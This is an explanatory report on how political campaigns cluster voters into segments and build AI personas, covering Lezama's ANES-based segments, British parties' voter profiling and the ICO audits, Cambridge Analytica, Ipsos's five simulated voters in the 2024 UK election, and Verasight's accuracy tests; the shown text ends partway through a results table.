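# AI-built voter groups and personas in political campaigns: risks, evidence and law

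## How voters are sorted into groups and turned into AI personas

Political campaigns usually divide voters into groups whose members share something, such as age, neighbourhood, past turnout or a view on immigration, and show each group the part of the programme most likely to interest it. A voter segment is a group put together because its members' data look alike. Microtargeting means using data about small segments, or single people, to choose which political messages to send them. Segmentation and microtargeting are both older than generative AI, but in the past few years language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, have become able to label the groups, answer questions in the voice of their typical members and write the messages.

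The process runs in five steps.

1. The campaign collects data about voters, from the electoral roll, doorstep canvassing, surveys, commercial records or online behaviour.
2. An analyst forms segments by grouping people whose data are similar. Surveys are useful here because they contain opinions.
3. The campaign assigns each voter on its list to a segment. Most of these voters never answered the survey, so this is a prediction from whatever the campaign does know about them.
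4. A language model receives a description of the segment and answers questions as a typical member would. This is an AI persona.
5. The campaign fits words and pictures to the segment, perhaps after trying drafts on the persona, and sends them to the voters it has assigned there.

Much of this process can be done without a persona that talks. The *Practical Handbook to Winning the Working Class* (2024), from the Working Families Party, a small left-wing party in the United States, profiles seven groups of working-class voters, such as "Diverse Disaffected Conservatives". Each two-page profile covers the group's priorities and the message frames that work best on it. The party and two partner organisations were also mapping the groups onto the national voter file, the list of registered voters, so that organisers could phone or advertise to one group at a time. Commercial firms sell similar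 products. Resonate (2024), an American data company, offered an "AI-driven segmentation" of voters into 10 segments, each with a persona for "analysis and activation" (activation is the industry term for reaching people with messages).

### Clustering, with six voters

Analysts usually form segments by clustering, which means grouping voters by how similar they are. A common method is k-means, in which the analyst chooses the number of groups, k. Suppose six voters each rate two issues from 0 to 10.

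| Voter | Public spending (0 = far less, 10 = far more) | Immigration (0 = far lower, 10 = far higher) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 2 |
| Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Carol | 3 | 6 |
| Dev | 8 | 7 |
| Ewa | 9 | 9 |
| Frank | 7 | 8 |

The method treats the scores as positions on a map and measures the straight line between them:

distance = √((difference on spending)² + (difference on immigration)²)

Ann and Bill are √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 apart. Ann and Ewa are √(8² + 7²) ≈ 10.6 apart.

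To make two groups, the computer picks two voters as provisional centres, say Ann and Dev, and puts everyone else with the nearer one. Carol is 4.5 from Ann and 5.1 from Dev, so she joins Ann and Bill. The computer then moves each centre to the average of its group, which gives (2, 3) for Ann, Bill and Carol and (8, 8) for Dev, Ewa and Frank. It measures all the distances again and switches anyone who is now nearer the other centre. It keeps recalculating the centres and distances until nobody switches group. In this example, nobody switches after the first round.

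But the result depends on the starting point. If the computer starts from Ann and Carol, then Dev, Ewa and Frank are all nearer to Carol, so she ends up in a group with them, and Ann and Bill form the other group. That grouping is also stable. To choose between the two groupings, the computer squares each voter's distance to the centre of their group and adds up the results. A lower total is better, so it chooses the first grouping, with a total of 20, over the second, with 26.75. Analysts therefore run the method from many random starts and keep the grouping with the lowest total. Carol is a border case, so the campaign letter she gets can depend on details such as the starting point.

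Replacing each voter with the centre of their group turns Carol into (2, 3), a person who wants less spending and lower immigration. That is about right on spending but wrong on immigration, where her score of 6 puts her slightly on the side of more. The group's immigration scores were 2, 1 and 6, so a persona built on the centre would hold a view that none of the three holds, and Carol would get a leaflet promising something she does not want. Persona researchers at the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) make the same point jokingly in a blog post, asking whether a persona should be middle-handed if half of your users are left-handed and half right-handed.

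Sorting voters into more groups loses less information about each individual, but the grouping serves no purpose if every voter ends up in a group of one. *On the steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas* (2023) placed survey respondents in a 16-dimensional space according to their opinions, ran k-means clustering with different numbers of groups, and checked each time how well the groups' centres represented the individuals. It settled on six groups using the "elbow" rule, which means stopping when further groups bring only small improvements. The rule involves judgement, and a campaign with the money for 20 different leaflets might reasonably choose another number.

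### A real build: Lezama's 15 segments

*Explore the Ideological Landscape*, by the economist and data scientist Guillermo Lezama (2026), is a project of this kind that anyone can try online. It is educational and has no campaign behind it. Its data come from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey. For the 2024 edition, ANES (2025) drew a nationally representative sample and interviewed people before and after the presidential election. The full release has 5,521 respondents.

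Lezama kept the respondents who said they would definitely or probably vote. He used about 50 policy questions (his pages give both 49 and 51) on subjects such as abortion, immigration, health care, crime and Israel. He dropped questions that more than a quarter of people had left blank, filled the remaining gaps with the median answer, and put the answers on a common scale. Then he ran k-means from 50 random starts. He measured distance with the formula above, but with about 50 terms under the root instead of two and extra weight on the questions where answers varied most.

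The result was 15 segments. Some do not fit on a left-right line, so a campaign that sorted people only by party would miss them. In some of these segments, members favour abortion rights, want strict immigration enforcement and voted for Trump. In others, they support a government jobs guarantee but oppose transgender protections.

Lezama settled on 15 groups after trying every number from 8 to 20. He scored each number on how well it separated the groups, with a small penalty for straying from 15 because he wanted fine detail, so the number is partly his choice. His separation score, the silhouette, compares a person's distance from their own group with their distance from the next nearest, on a scale from −1 to 1. It was 0.045, which means that the average respondent is almost as close to a neighbouring group as to their own. His stability score was 0.54, where 1 means that repeated runs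 produce identical groups and 0 means that they agree no more than chance would. Lezama acknowledges these limits, calling the segments "fuzzy ideological prototypes".

The labels add another distortion. For each segment, Lezama found the questions on which it differed most from its nearest neighbours and had Claude, Anthropic's model, propose a short name based on them. Because the name describes how the segment differs from similar ones, a strategist who remembers only the name will think the group is more sharply defined than the data support.

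Assigning people to groups is harder than forming the groups. Visitors to the site answer ten questions, which Lezama picked as the best predictors. Their answers place 61% of people in the right segment, compared with 79% when all 49 questions are used. A party that knows only a voter's address, age and turnout history has less information than either set of answers provides.

Each segment then gets a persona. The model receives the group's average positions as explicit stances and replies as a typical member. Visitors can also set two or three personas to debate a topic. To test the approach, Lezama drew 200 respondents at random. *AI Voter Personas*, his short summary of the project, describes them as "held-out", but he hid only three of their answers, all about crime. The model was given a respondent's answers to 46 other policy questions and predicted those three. He also tried a much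 cheaper method, in which the model received only the 15 group profiles and each of 4,670 respondents was assigned the prediction for their group. The table gives the share of predictions that were exactly right, with the share within one point of the true answer in brackets.

| Question | Random guess | From the group's profile | From the person's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to urban unrest (7-point scale) | 14% (37%) | 28% (67%) | 30.5% (67%) |
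| Death penalty (4-point scale) | 25% (61%) | 47% (81%) | 46.5% (85%) |
| Federal spending on crime (5-point scale) | 20% (51%) | 23% (83%) | 44.5% (90%) |

The group's profile predicted views on the death penalty as well as the person's own answers did. On crime spending, the profile was barely better than guessing, and using the person's own answers nearly doubled the score. That gap is the accuracy lost by using the group's centre in place of the individual voter. Small changes in procedure also mattered. When Lezama asked only for the group's most common answer, without written reasoning, the share of correct predictions on urban unrest rose from 28% to 36%.

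Beating random guessing shows little, since always giving the most common answer would probably beat it too. The group method may also have had an advantage, because crime questions were among those used to form the segments. Even the best method got more than half of individual answers wrong. Lezama's summary reports that accuracy improved once the model knew people's demographics, but in the fuller results exact matches rose by only about a point on two questions and fell by 3.5 points on the third. After an earlier round with a smaller model, described in *LLM Validation Experiment Results*, he concluded that the chat suits conversation but should not be used to fill in missing data about people, which seems right. A campaign might still ignore this advice, because the group method took 15 calls to the model and predicting everyone individually would have taken about 4,670.

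### Kinds of persona

Lezama's personas are one of several types, which differ mainly in their grounding, or how closely a persona is tied to data about real voters. The oldest and simplest type is the archetype, a short written description of a segment's typical member, often with a nickname, which needs no software. The other three types appear in *Fake Plastic Voters*, a paper on simulated focus groups by Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026).

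An ungrounded persona is a language model given a brief character sketch but no voter data, so its answers reflect its training. A synthetic population is a large set of artificial voters whose mix of ages, incomes, past votes and other traits matches a real electorate, although no member copies a real person. A digital twin, as *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines it, is built from one person's real responses and has to answer new questions as that person would. Novelli and colleagues use the term more strictly, for a copy that keeps updating as new data arrive, but they also allow a twin of a group. Lezama's personas fall between the ungrounded persona and the twin because they are based on a real survey, but each represents an average rather than one person.

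Whatever the type, a persona whose answers take the place of a real person's in a poll or focus group is a synthetic respondent.

A twin needs a great deal of personal data, including political opinions when it is used in politics, while an ungrounded persona needs none. Novelli and colleagues therefore do not treat the most grounded tool as automatically the best one.

### What AI changes

A live focus group has six to ten people, lasts up to two hours and can take weeks to organise, while simulated results are ready within hours. Polling has also become harder. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, got answers from 36% of the people it called in 1997 and from 6% by 2018. Simulated voters always respond, as *Using AI for Political Polling*, by Berger, Schneier and colleagues, pointed out in 2024. A strategist can ask them about one policy, then about two variants of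 it, and then ask only the older men in rural districts, without recruiting anybody. The price is also falling. *Characterizing the Ability of LLMs to Recapitulate Americans' Distributional Responses*, by Gong, Sanders and Schneier, reports a method that predicts poll answers more accurately than simulating respondents one at a time, and for much less money.

Covering fifteen segments, four policies and three formats takes 180 separate messages, which is a lot of work for a press office but very little for a language model. AI can also collect new data on voters while sending them messages. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that hold personal text conversations with thousands of voters at once and record what each one wants, for use in later messages. Experiments have tested whether tailored messages persuade people any better than a single good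 one.

Novelli and colleagues accept using simulation to narrow down a list of draft messages, with more checking against real people as the stakes rise. However, they reject using it at any level of risk to find out how voters form their views, because models tend towards agreeable, average opinions and leave out minority ones.

### The case for segmentation, and the possible harms

The usual democratic argument for segmentation is that people care about different things. A tenant wants to know a party's plans for rents and a farmer its plans for subsidies, and neither is likely to read a whole manifesto to find out. *Online Political Microtargeting* lists several possible benefits, including a closer match between campaigns and voters' concerns, and higher engagement and participation. Better segments can also reveal combinations of views that party labels hide, as Lezama's do. Small parties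 may gain most from cheap tools. Novelli and colleagues accept that simulation could be a net gain for a party with no tradition of talking to voters in depth.

These methods could also cause five kinds of harm. The first is manipulation, which means influencing people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement instead of giving them reasons. Novelli and colleagues want parties to rule out simulating a rival's voters to design attacks on them, or using personas to tune messages that keep people from voting. The second is wrong or intrusive inference. A campaign may guess a voter's view on immigration incorrectly, or correctly guess something the voter never chose to reveal, which was the complaint about Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that built voter profiles from Facebook data. The third is contradictory promises, since a party can present itself as a different single-issue party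 to each group, and no group sees what the others were told. The fourth is neglect, because a campaign that ranks groups by expected return has little reason to speak to people who seldom vote or whose minds look settled. The fifth is that parties may mistake simulated opinion for real opinion. Berger and colleagues found that early AI personas with liberal profiles mostly opposed American involvement in Ukraine and conservative ones supported it, the reverse of real opinion after the 2022 invasion, because the model's training data stopped in September 2021. Barrie and Cerina (2026) report in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* that personas also hold tidier sets of beliefs than people do. A party faction could rerun a simulation until it got the answer it wanted. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaign technology at Syracuse University, worries in an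 interview with Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, that leaders will take their idea of the public from AI and then repeat it to the public as fact.

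## The voter profiles kept by British parties

The best public evidence about the data British campaigns hold comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. The ICO opened an inquiry in May 2017, after *The Observer* newspaper alleged that Cambridge Analytica had helped the Leave.EU campaign target voters before the 2016 referendum on EU membership. Over the next three years, the inquiry expanded to cover Facebook, data brokers (companies that trade in personal information) and the parties themselves. It examined profiling, the automated use of personal data to judge or predict something about a person.

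### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica was the trading name of a British company, SCL Elections, but it became notorious for its work in the United States. The ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018), a report to Parliament, describes how the company got its Facebook data. In 2014 Facebook still let older apps, but not new ones, collect data about their users' friends, and Cambridge Analytica had no app. The company approached David Stillwell, a Cambridge University researcher with a large Facebook dataset, who refused on data-protection grounds. Aleksandr Kogan, another academic with links to the university, agreed to do the work with his own app.

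A survey firm paid people less than a dollar each to take a personality test in Kogan's app, and up to 320,000 did. The app collected the pages they had liked on Facebook and, unless privacy settings blocked it, the pages their friends had liked. Facebook estimated that the app collected data on up to 87 million people. At least a million of them were in Britain. Kogan's company looked for patterns linking likes to test results and used them to predict the personalities of friends who had not taken the test. Cambridge Analytica matched the predictions to its own records by name, date of birth and location, adding to its files on about 30 million American voters. Its analysts added scores for partisanship and other traits, and identified groups of similar people for campaigns to advertise to.

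The ICO concluded that this was a serious breach of data-protection law, because nobody had told these people that a consultancy would receive their data and infer their politics from it. It would have imposed a substantial fine, but the company had already gone into administration. The ICO fined Facebook £500,000, the maximum the law then allowed.

Elizabeth Denham, then the Information Commissioner, wrote to Parliament about the firm's methods after her staff had tried to reconstruct its work from seized computers (ICO, 2020). She described "well recognised processes using commonly available technology". The firm's analysts had downloaded free code libraries, tried the standard models in them and kept whichever predicted best. The firm advertised over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which Denham thought was probably an exaggeration. One of the larger datasets her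 staff traced had about 500 data points each on 160 million people, and another had 3,000 each on 100 million.

Denham also doubted the predictions. The models had some success with people whose data had been used to build them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else, and some of the firm's own staff were sceptical. A model can learn patterns peculiar to the people whose data it was built on, so its accuracy for them is weak evidence of its accuracy for others. The ICO did not test whether the adverts changed any votes, and could not establish which parts of a campaign, if any, had used Kogan's data.

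Denham found that Cambridge Analytica did no work on the referendum beyond some early work on membership data from UKIP, the anti-EU party. Kogan had supplied the firm with data on American voters only. AggregateIQ, a Canadian company, worked for the official Leave campaign, Vote Leave, and used its data to build "lookalike audiences", groups of Facebook users who resemble the people on a list. AggregateIQ had also worked for Cambridge Analytica in the United States, and some MPs suspected that the two companies were closer than the ICO believed. Kevin Brennan, a Labour MP, pressed Denham on this at the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Online harms and the ethics of data* (2021) hearing, citing a Canadian regulator's conclusion that AggregateIQ had used Cambridge Analytica datasets illegally. Denham stood by her finding that the two companies had no close relationship at the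 time of the referendum.

If Denham was right about the methods, the unusual part of the affair was the source of the data. Any party with a voter list, purchased data and a competent analyst could score voters in much the same way, and the three largest British parties were already doing so.

### The audits of seven parties

In 2018 the ICO sent warning letters to 11 parties. Its concerns included parties buying marketing lists without checking how the seller had obtained them, and guessing voters' ethnicity or age and adding the guesses to electoral roll data. Between June and September 2019 it audited seven parties: the Conservatives, Labour, the Liberal Democrats, the Scottish National Party (SNP), Plaid Cymru, the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) and UKIP. Auditors read policies, visited offices, interviewed staff and inspected a selection of records. In November 2020 the ICO published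 a single summary, *Audits of data protection compliance by UK political parties*, instead of seven reports, so it is often unclear which party a criticism applies to.

All seven parties started with the electoral register, which has more than 45 million entries, and attached their other data to it. They typically added the marked register (which shows who voted at past elections, but not how), answers people had given on the doorstep or by phone, and public sources such as the census and the Land Registry. The SNP, Plaid Cymru, the DUP and UKIP bought no commercial data. The three largest parties did, and much of it was inferred data, meaning predictions about people rather than information they had supplied themselves.

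| | Conservatives | Labour | Liberal Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchased estimates | Job status, income, children, family structure, education, gender | The same | 25 attributes, including age and the likelihood of reading a newspaper |
| Ready-made segments, by postcode, household and person | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| Origin, ethnicity and religion guessed from names | Yes, for 10 million voters | Had stopped buying data derived from names, apart from gender | None reported |
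| Who calculated the scores | The party, with outside consultants | Party staff | An outside analytics company |

The scores predicted how likely each person was to support a party, to turn out and, at the Liberal Democrats, to switch. Parties used such scores to choose whom to canvass, email, phone or advertise to.

A made-up case shows how a score decides who gets a visit. Suppose there are only two parties, and a knock on the door makes a person five percentage points more likely to vote, whichever side they are on. A hundred visits then produce five extra votes. If the people visited each have an 80% chance of supporting the party, four of those votes go to it and one to its opponent, a net gain of three. If their chance is 30%, the party gains 1.5 votes and hands its opponent 3.5, a net loss of two. In general:

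net votes = visits × rise in turnout × (2 × support score − 1)

A party that wants to raise turnout should therefore stay away from everyone who scores below 50%.

The three largest parties also sent Facebook scrambled versions of voters' phone numbers and email addresses. Facebook matched these to its own users, showed those users the party's adverts, and could then find other users who resembled them. The parties' privacy notices did not make this clear. The parties had also not properly checked that their suppliers had collected data lawfully, and some relied on legal grounds that did not fit what they were doing.

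The ICO classed 70% of its recommendations as urgent or high priority, according to its press release *UK political parties must improve data protection practices*, carried by the government news site WiredGov. But it fined nobody. Denham said the parties had received the recommendations well and promised to make the changes, so the ICO relied on voluntary compliance and kept the option of formal action. She also noted that the law had come into force less than a year before the audit process began.

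### Ethnicity and religion guessed from names

The Conservatives bought onomastic data, which is information derived from people's names. A supplier used voters' first names and surnames to estimate their country of origin, ethnic origin and religion, and the party attached the estimates to 10 million records, more than a fifth of the register.

Names are a better guide to ethnicity and religion for some people than for others. Lee is both an English and a Chinese surname, many Black Britons of Caribbean descent have English surnames, and some people change their name when they marry. The auditors did not publish an error rate, but if the estimates were wrong for only one person in ten, a million voters would have had a false ethnicity or religion on file.

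Ethnicity and religion are special category data, which have extra legal protection. Labour had stopped buying such data because it could not justify doing so under the new law. In its summary, the ICO did not call the Conservatives' purchase unlawful, but said that any party without a specific legal ground for using such data must stop. Open Rights Group, a British digital rights campaign group, objected in *10,000,000 voters racially profiled by Conservatives* that the Conservatives' profiling looked like a plain breach of the law, and asked what would justify enforcement if profiling on this scale did not.

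In December 2020 John Whittingdale, the minister for data, told the Commons that the regulator had found no breach of the law. Denham contradicted him at the committee hearing the following month. Under repeated questions from John Nicolson, an SNP member, she said it was "illegal to collect the ethnicity data". Hansard's *Wednesday 27th January 2021* (2021) records that Nicolson raised the minister's statement in the Commons the next day. Denham's policy was "engagement first, enforcement second". She told the committee that the ICO had evidence that the Conservatives had deleted the data after its recommendation, and that it would have ordered the deletion if they had refused.

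That policy got the data deleted, apparently without a court case. But it also meant that a party could buy unlawful data on 10 million people, use it until an auditor noticed and pay no fine. Parties would therefore have little reason not to buy similar data.

### What individual voters found in their files

The auditors looked at systems and policies. The main source on the contents of individual files is *Who Do They Think We Are?*, a study for Open Rights Group by Crowe, Rice and Delli Santi (2020). During the 2019 general election the group encouraged people to make subject access requests, which oblige an organisation to give people the personal data it holds on them. It then analysed replies that people agreed to share, 25 from the Liberal Democrats and 17 from the Conservatives. Nobody who applied to Labour got a meaningful reply within the legal time limit, so the findings on Labour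 come from files that some of the group's staff had obtained earlier. These files ran to as many as 100 pages per person, in more than 80 categories.

| Party | Name of the field | What it estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Remain_score | Strength of support for staying in the EU |
| Labour | LabTorySwitch | Likelihood of switching between parties |
| Labour | Weekeve | Likelihood of answering the door after 5pm on a weekday |
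| Labour | Childcare | Importance of childcare to the person, ranked within the constituency |
| Conservative | Mysticism | Religion |
| Conservative | Mother Tongue | First language |
| Conservative | NewspaperDailyMailPercentage2019 | Likelihood of reading and enjoying the *Daily Mail* |
| Liberal Democrat | Origins Age | Age, guessed from the person's name |
| Liberal Democrat | Soft tory | Likelihood of being a lukewarm Conservative |

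Labour supplied definitions with its data, but some of the other meanings are the researchers' own interpretations of the labels. Many of the Liberal Democrat files were almost blank. The study identified some of the suppliers that the ICO had not named. Most of the Conservatives' inferred data came from Experian, the credit reference company, whose product Mosaic appeared repeatedly in both Conservative and Labour files.

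The web version of *Political Parties and Data Profiling* includes a Labour field, "Mosaic_origins_cel", that the PDF leaves out. The researchers describe it as an estimate of ethnicity. This appears to conflict with Denham's statement to MPs that parties other than the Conservatives were not collecting ethnicity data. Both could be true if the staff files date from before Labour stopped buying such data, but the study does not give their dates.

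Crowe and colleagues then asked people who had received replies how accurate those replies were. About 57% chose "mostly inaccurate" or "completely inaccurate", and 3% chose "completely accurate". One person complained that the Conservatives had recorded them as a poorly educated, tabloid-reading Labour supporter who had voted Leave, and that every detail was wrong.

These figures are weak evidence. The researchers call the exercise preliminary and do not say how many people answered, and people who join a digital rights campaign may be unusual in ways that make them harder to predict. People's judgments of their own scores are also an unreliable test of accuracy. If a party gives 100 voters a 70% chance of supporting it and 70 of them do, the score is accurate, yet the other 30 will see a mistake in their file. A profile can be wrong about many individuals and still be worth paying for if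 it works better than knocking on doors at random. However, the complaints covered age, income and gender as well as opinions, and a wrong gender is harder to excuse as a matter of probability. The complaints also fit Lezama's experiment, in which most individual predictions were wrong even though the model had far more information about each person's views than a party usually does.

### How a wrong profile does harm

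Some participants found the errors reassuring. One said that a party that understood them so poorly was unlikely to manipulate them successfully, and Crowe and colleagues joked that the profiling was "more Mr Bean than Machiavelli". That may be right about manipulation, but errors cause other kinds of harm.

The most common harm from a wrong profile is probably neglect. In *Voters angered by stereotyping by UK parties*, Open Rights Group pointed out that a wrong profile can cut people off from parties they might support. In the two-party example above, a loyal supporter with a mistaken score of 30% gets no visit. The mistake is then hard to correct, because the party would have learned her real views from that visit. People who are unlike their neighbours are most at risk, because much of the data parties buy describes the typical resident of a postcode.

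Guesses about ethnicity and religion can insult people whether the guesses are right or wrong. A candidate who sends festival greetings to households based on their surnames will write to some families who do not keep the festival, and will show the rest that the party has classified them by religion. Participants in the study described feeling stereotyped and spied upon, and one was angry at being profiled even though many of the details were inaccurate. Another feared that the errors might affect their credit. The researchers found no evidence of this, but the worry is understandable when the supplier is a credit reference company.

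Errors in the file also carry over into anything built on it. If a party puts voters in the wrong segment and then consults an AI persona of that segment, the answers will describe the wrong people, even if the persona perfectly imitates the segment's typical member.

Open Rights Group wanted parties to profile only people who had agreed to it. As a less intrusive option, it suggested profiling areas instead of individuals. Area profiles would be wrong about just as many people, but the party would no longer hold guesses about each named person.

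### Since the audits

The ICO said in November 2020 that it would check on the parties' progress later that year. In January 2021 Denham told MPs that a report on which recommendations the parties had adopted was due in June. No such report appears to have been published. The ICO did publish its promised guidance for campaigners, and one page, *Collecting personal data*, covers what parties should tell people when they gather data face to face.

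The audits also missed some parties. The ICO (2024) confirmed in response to a freedom-of-information request that it had not audited the Green Party of England and Wales in 2019 or since, although it had sent the party one of its 2018 warning letters. The Brexit Party, now Reform UK, was not among the seven parties audited either.

Since 2020 the ICO has taken some action against parties, but not over profiling. It fined the Conservatives £10,000 over 51 unwanted marketing emails, as WiredGov reported in *Conservative Party fined £10,000 for sending unlawful emails* (2021). It reprimanded Labour for its handling of subject access requests. According to The Independent, the party had received 352 requests by November 2022 and had answered 78% of them late or not at all. In June 2024 the ICO (2024) closed a case about tracking cookies on a Conservative tax calculator with advice and no penalty.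 Emails and late replies are easier to police than profiling because people notice them and complain, while most people never see their own scores.

The parties have volunteered little information. According to the BBC's *Your data and how it is used to gain your vote*, only the Liberal Democrats said they had not used data brokers in the 2019 election, because they thought using them would break the law. Yet the auditors had found the party buying 25 attributes per voter a few months earlier, so it either stopped before the election or did not consider its supplier a broker. The Conservatives said they bought commercial data but did not say what they did with it, and Labour did not reply.

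The most recent outside study, *Moral Hazard* (Ohrvik-Stott, 2025), was again for Open Rights Group. It covers the design and privacy policies of the canvassing apps that the Conservatives, Labour and the Liberal Democrats used in the 2024 general election. In its summary, the group warned of a "data arms race" that may be pushing parties to neglect safeguards. It also found that parties disclose too little about their use of the data to rule out unlawful use. A study of apps cannot show how a party scores voters at headquarters.

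It is not publicly known whether any British party was running a language model on its voter file in 2025 or 2026. It would be a small step, because a party that holds ready-made segments and estimates of each person's income, family, newspaper and likely vote already has the material to write an AI persona's description. Voters can ask parties what data they hold on them, and Open Rights Group's *Who do political parties think we are?* tool now sends requests to Reform UK as well as the older parties. But the replies people received in 2019 did not explain how parties had calculated the scores or what they used them for, and a persona that stands for a whole segment might not appear in any one voter's file.

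## Five AI voters in the 2024 British general election

The parties keep quiet about their methods, but the British arm of Ipsos, a polling company based in Paris, has published the results of its own work with AI voters. During the 2024 general election campaign, it created AI personas of five undecided voters and showed them speeches, manifestos and candidates' statements until polling day on 4 July. The research and development project, *Marginal Moments*, was meant partly to find out how closely AI voters resemble real ones.

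### How Ipsos built the personas

Ipsos began with its own polling on who the undecided voters were and which issues they cared about most. It then wrote five characters, with jobs, families, interests and preferred news sources, and placed each one in an English seat that looked likely to be close. The team kept to England to avoid including the Scottish and Welsh parties, according to Kay-McClean in *A new lens*, an article on the Market Research Society's news site.

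| Persona | Character | Constituency | Seat history in Ipsos's notes | Winner in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penny | 64, retired | South Norfolk | Conservative since 1950, Labour second | Labour |
| Darren | 45, unemployed | Great Yarmouth | Conservative, but tends to follow the national vote | Reform UK |
| Priya | 37, social worker | Woking | Conservative since 1950, Liberal Democrats close behind | Liberal Democrat |
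| Rupert | 56, finance manager | Chester South and Eddisbury | New seat, made from Labour and Conservative areas | Conservative |
| Chloe | 19, bartender | West Dorset | Conservative, Liberal Democrats usually second | Liberal Democrat |

Ipsos ran the personas on Ipsos Facto, its in-house assistant, which uses models from Google and OpenAI. Each persona had a single chat, which opened with messages describing the character, their constituency and their main political concerns. All later messages went into the same chat, so the model could draw on its earlier answers. Ipsos asked all five personas the same questions and followed up when an answer lacked detail.

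These personas had little grounding. Polling shaped the character sketches, but no real voter's answers stood behind Penny or Darren.

### What they read and how they changed their minds

The party leaders' launch speeches made little impression on the personas. Ipsos then gave each persona five full manifestos, which few real voters would read, and every persona except Chloe began to lean towards a party. National service was the least popular policy, especially with the younger personas and those with children. News summaries of the leaders' debates changed little, because the personas' answers focused on parties they were already considering.

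Statements from local candidates had much more effect. After reading them, four of the five personas preferred a candidate from a party they had not favoured before. Penny's answers varied between the Liberal Democrat, who seemed to care about the community, and the Conservative, who seemed more likely to get things done. Darren's answers favoured the Conservative for his time in the army and in business, and Chloe's favoured the Green for his local roots, but neither candidate won the seat.

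Finally, Ipsos showed the personas local and national polls and asked how they would vote. The polls did not change their opinions of the parties but did prompt talk of tactical voting. All five decided to vote, and three chose the candidate who went on to win. When told the results, most were positive about their new MP, including some who had voted for somebody else.

Ipsos staff acknowledged in a webinar for researchers that the candidates' statements had influenced the AI voters more than polling of real voters would suggest, according to the *CAQDAS Webinar Summary* from the CAQDAS Networking Project, a University of Surrey group that advises on research software. This is probably because a model treats everything it is given as relevant, whereas a real bartender in West Dorset may never see a candidate's statement.

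Bang, Kim and Min (2026) measured a similar effect in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They used an American experiment in which people read a news item on a subject such as crime or health care and then gave their views on public spending. Reading the item moved real people's opinions on that subject by about 0.10 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary). The opinions of personas running on Qwen, an open Chinese model, moved by 0.64, and those of personas running on Google's Gemma moved by 0.45. A campaign that tests a leaflet on such personas will therefore tend to overestimate the leaflet's effect.

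### What Ipsos thinks personas are for

Ipsos found the personas useful for reading long documents quickly, giving creative reactions and explaining which part of their character lay behind an answer. It also valued their answers to questions that a real person might be too uncomfortable to answer honestly. That last benefit is doubtful because a persona such as Priya has no private opinions to reveal. The model can only write what it has learned that people like her might hide, though its answers could still suggest questions for real interviews.

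The team also asked which film or song each manifesto would be. Eileen Irvin, who co-heads survey research at Ipsos, told Kay-McClean that real people would struggle with this question but that it suits an AI. The five personas gave different titles from very similar genres, and Irvin thought the answers reflected how each party was communicating. If so, the exercise is a decent analysis of a manifesto's tone, which a party might want, but it reveals little about five different voters.

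Ipsos acknowledges that personas cannot reproduce the complexity of human decisions, and that an over-detailed character can shut out minority views. Some answers contradicted each other, and the model portrayed Chloe, at 19, as unable to engage with political debates. The personas also "had a bit of a shelf life", as Irvin put it, and coped badly when Ipsos later showed them polls with Reform UK in the lead.

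### What three out of five proves

The personas picked three of the five winners correctly, which is about what guessing would produce. If each seat had two serious candidates and Ipsos had tossed a coin in each, it would have had a 50% chance of getting at least three right. Of the 32 equally likely patterns of right and wrong guesses, ten have exactly three right, five have four right and one has all five right, for a total of 16. With three serious candidates in each seat and a random pick among them, the chance of getting at least three right is 51 in 243, or about 21%.

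Even a perfect score would have been weak evidence, because guessing by coin toss would get all five right about 3% of the time. To reliably distinguish a method that is right 60% of the time from coin tossing, Ipsos would have needed around 200 seats. The personas also had local polling data before they chose, so some of their success may be due to that polling.

A more basic problem with counting winners is that realistic voters often back losers. If the winner of a seat takes 40% of the vote, a persona that perfectly imitated a randomly chosen voter would pick the winner only 40% of the time. Five such personas would pick three or more winners in about 32% of elections, so a low score would not have shown that they were unrealistic either.

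Turnout is a slightly better test. All five personas voted, in an election where turnout was about 60%. Five real people who each had a 60% chance of voting would all vote only about 8% of the time. Asking the personas for a final choice may have encouraged them to vote, and five is still a very small sample. A proper test needs hundreds of personas and real people's answers to compare with theirs.

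### Larger tests against real people

Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, tested AI personas for Verasight, an American survey company. Verasight polled 1,500 adults in June 2025. For each of them, Morris wrote a short description covering age, sex, race, education, income, state, ideology and party, and asked a model to answer as that person. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome, but it publishes its prompts and errors in detail.

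The best of the OpenAI models he tried, GPT-4o-mini, missed the real percentages by an average of 4 points, and the worst missed by 23. Among the real people, 42% approved of Donald Trump's performance as president, 55% disapproved and 3% did not know. GPT-4o-mini's figures were 39%, 60% and 0%.

The errors were larger within groups, which matters more to a campaign because it divides voters into groups. They averaged 8 points across age and racial groups. Among Black respondents, 70% disapproved of Trump, compared with 85% of their AI stand-ins. Across all groups, about one in five people who disapproved of Trump had a stand-in that approved.

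The worst result was on a newer question, whether to limit local zoning rules so that developers can build more homes. Among real people, 28% wanted to limit the rules, 43% wanted to keep them and 29% did not know. Among the AI respondents, 59% wanted to limit them, 41% wanted to keep them and none were unsure, so a campaign relying on the model would have backed the less popular side.

Verasight repeated the exercise with newer models.

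| Test | Model | What it asked | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, August 2025 | GPT-4o-mini, the best of those tried | Trump approval | 4 points (8 within age and racial groups) |
| Morris and Leff (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* | GPT-5.2 | 52 questions on six subjects | 14.5 points (12.1 on politics) |
| Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* | GPT-5.4 in a purpose-built system | 16 political questions | 6.6 points (10.4 to 13.8 within party groups) |

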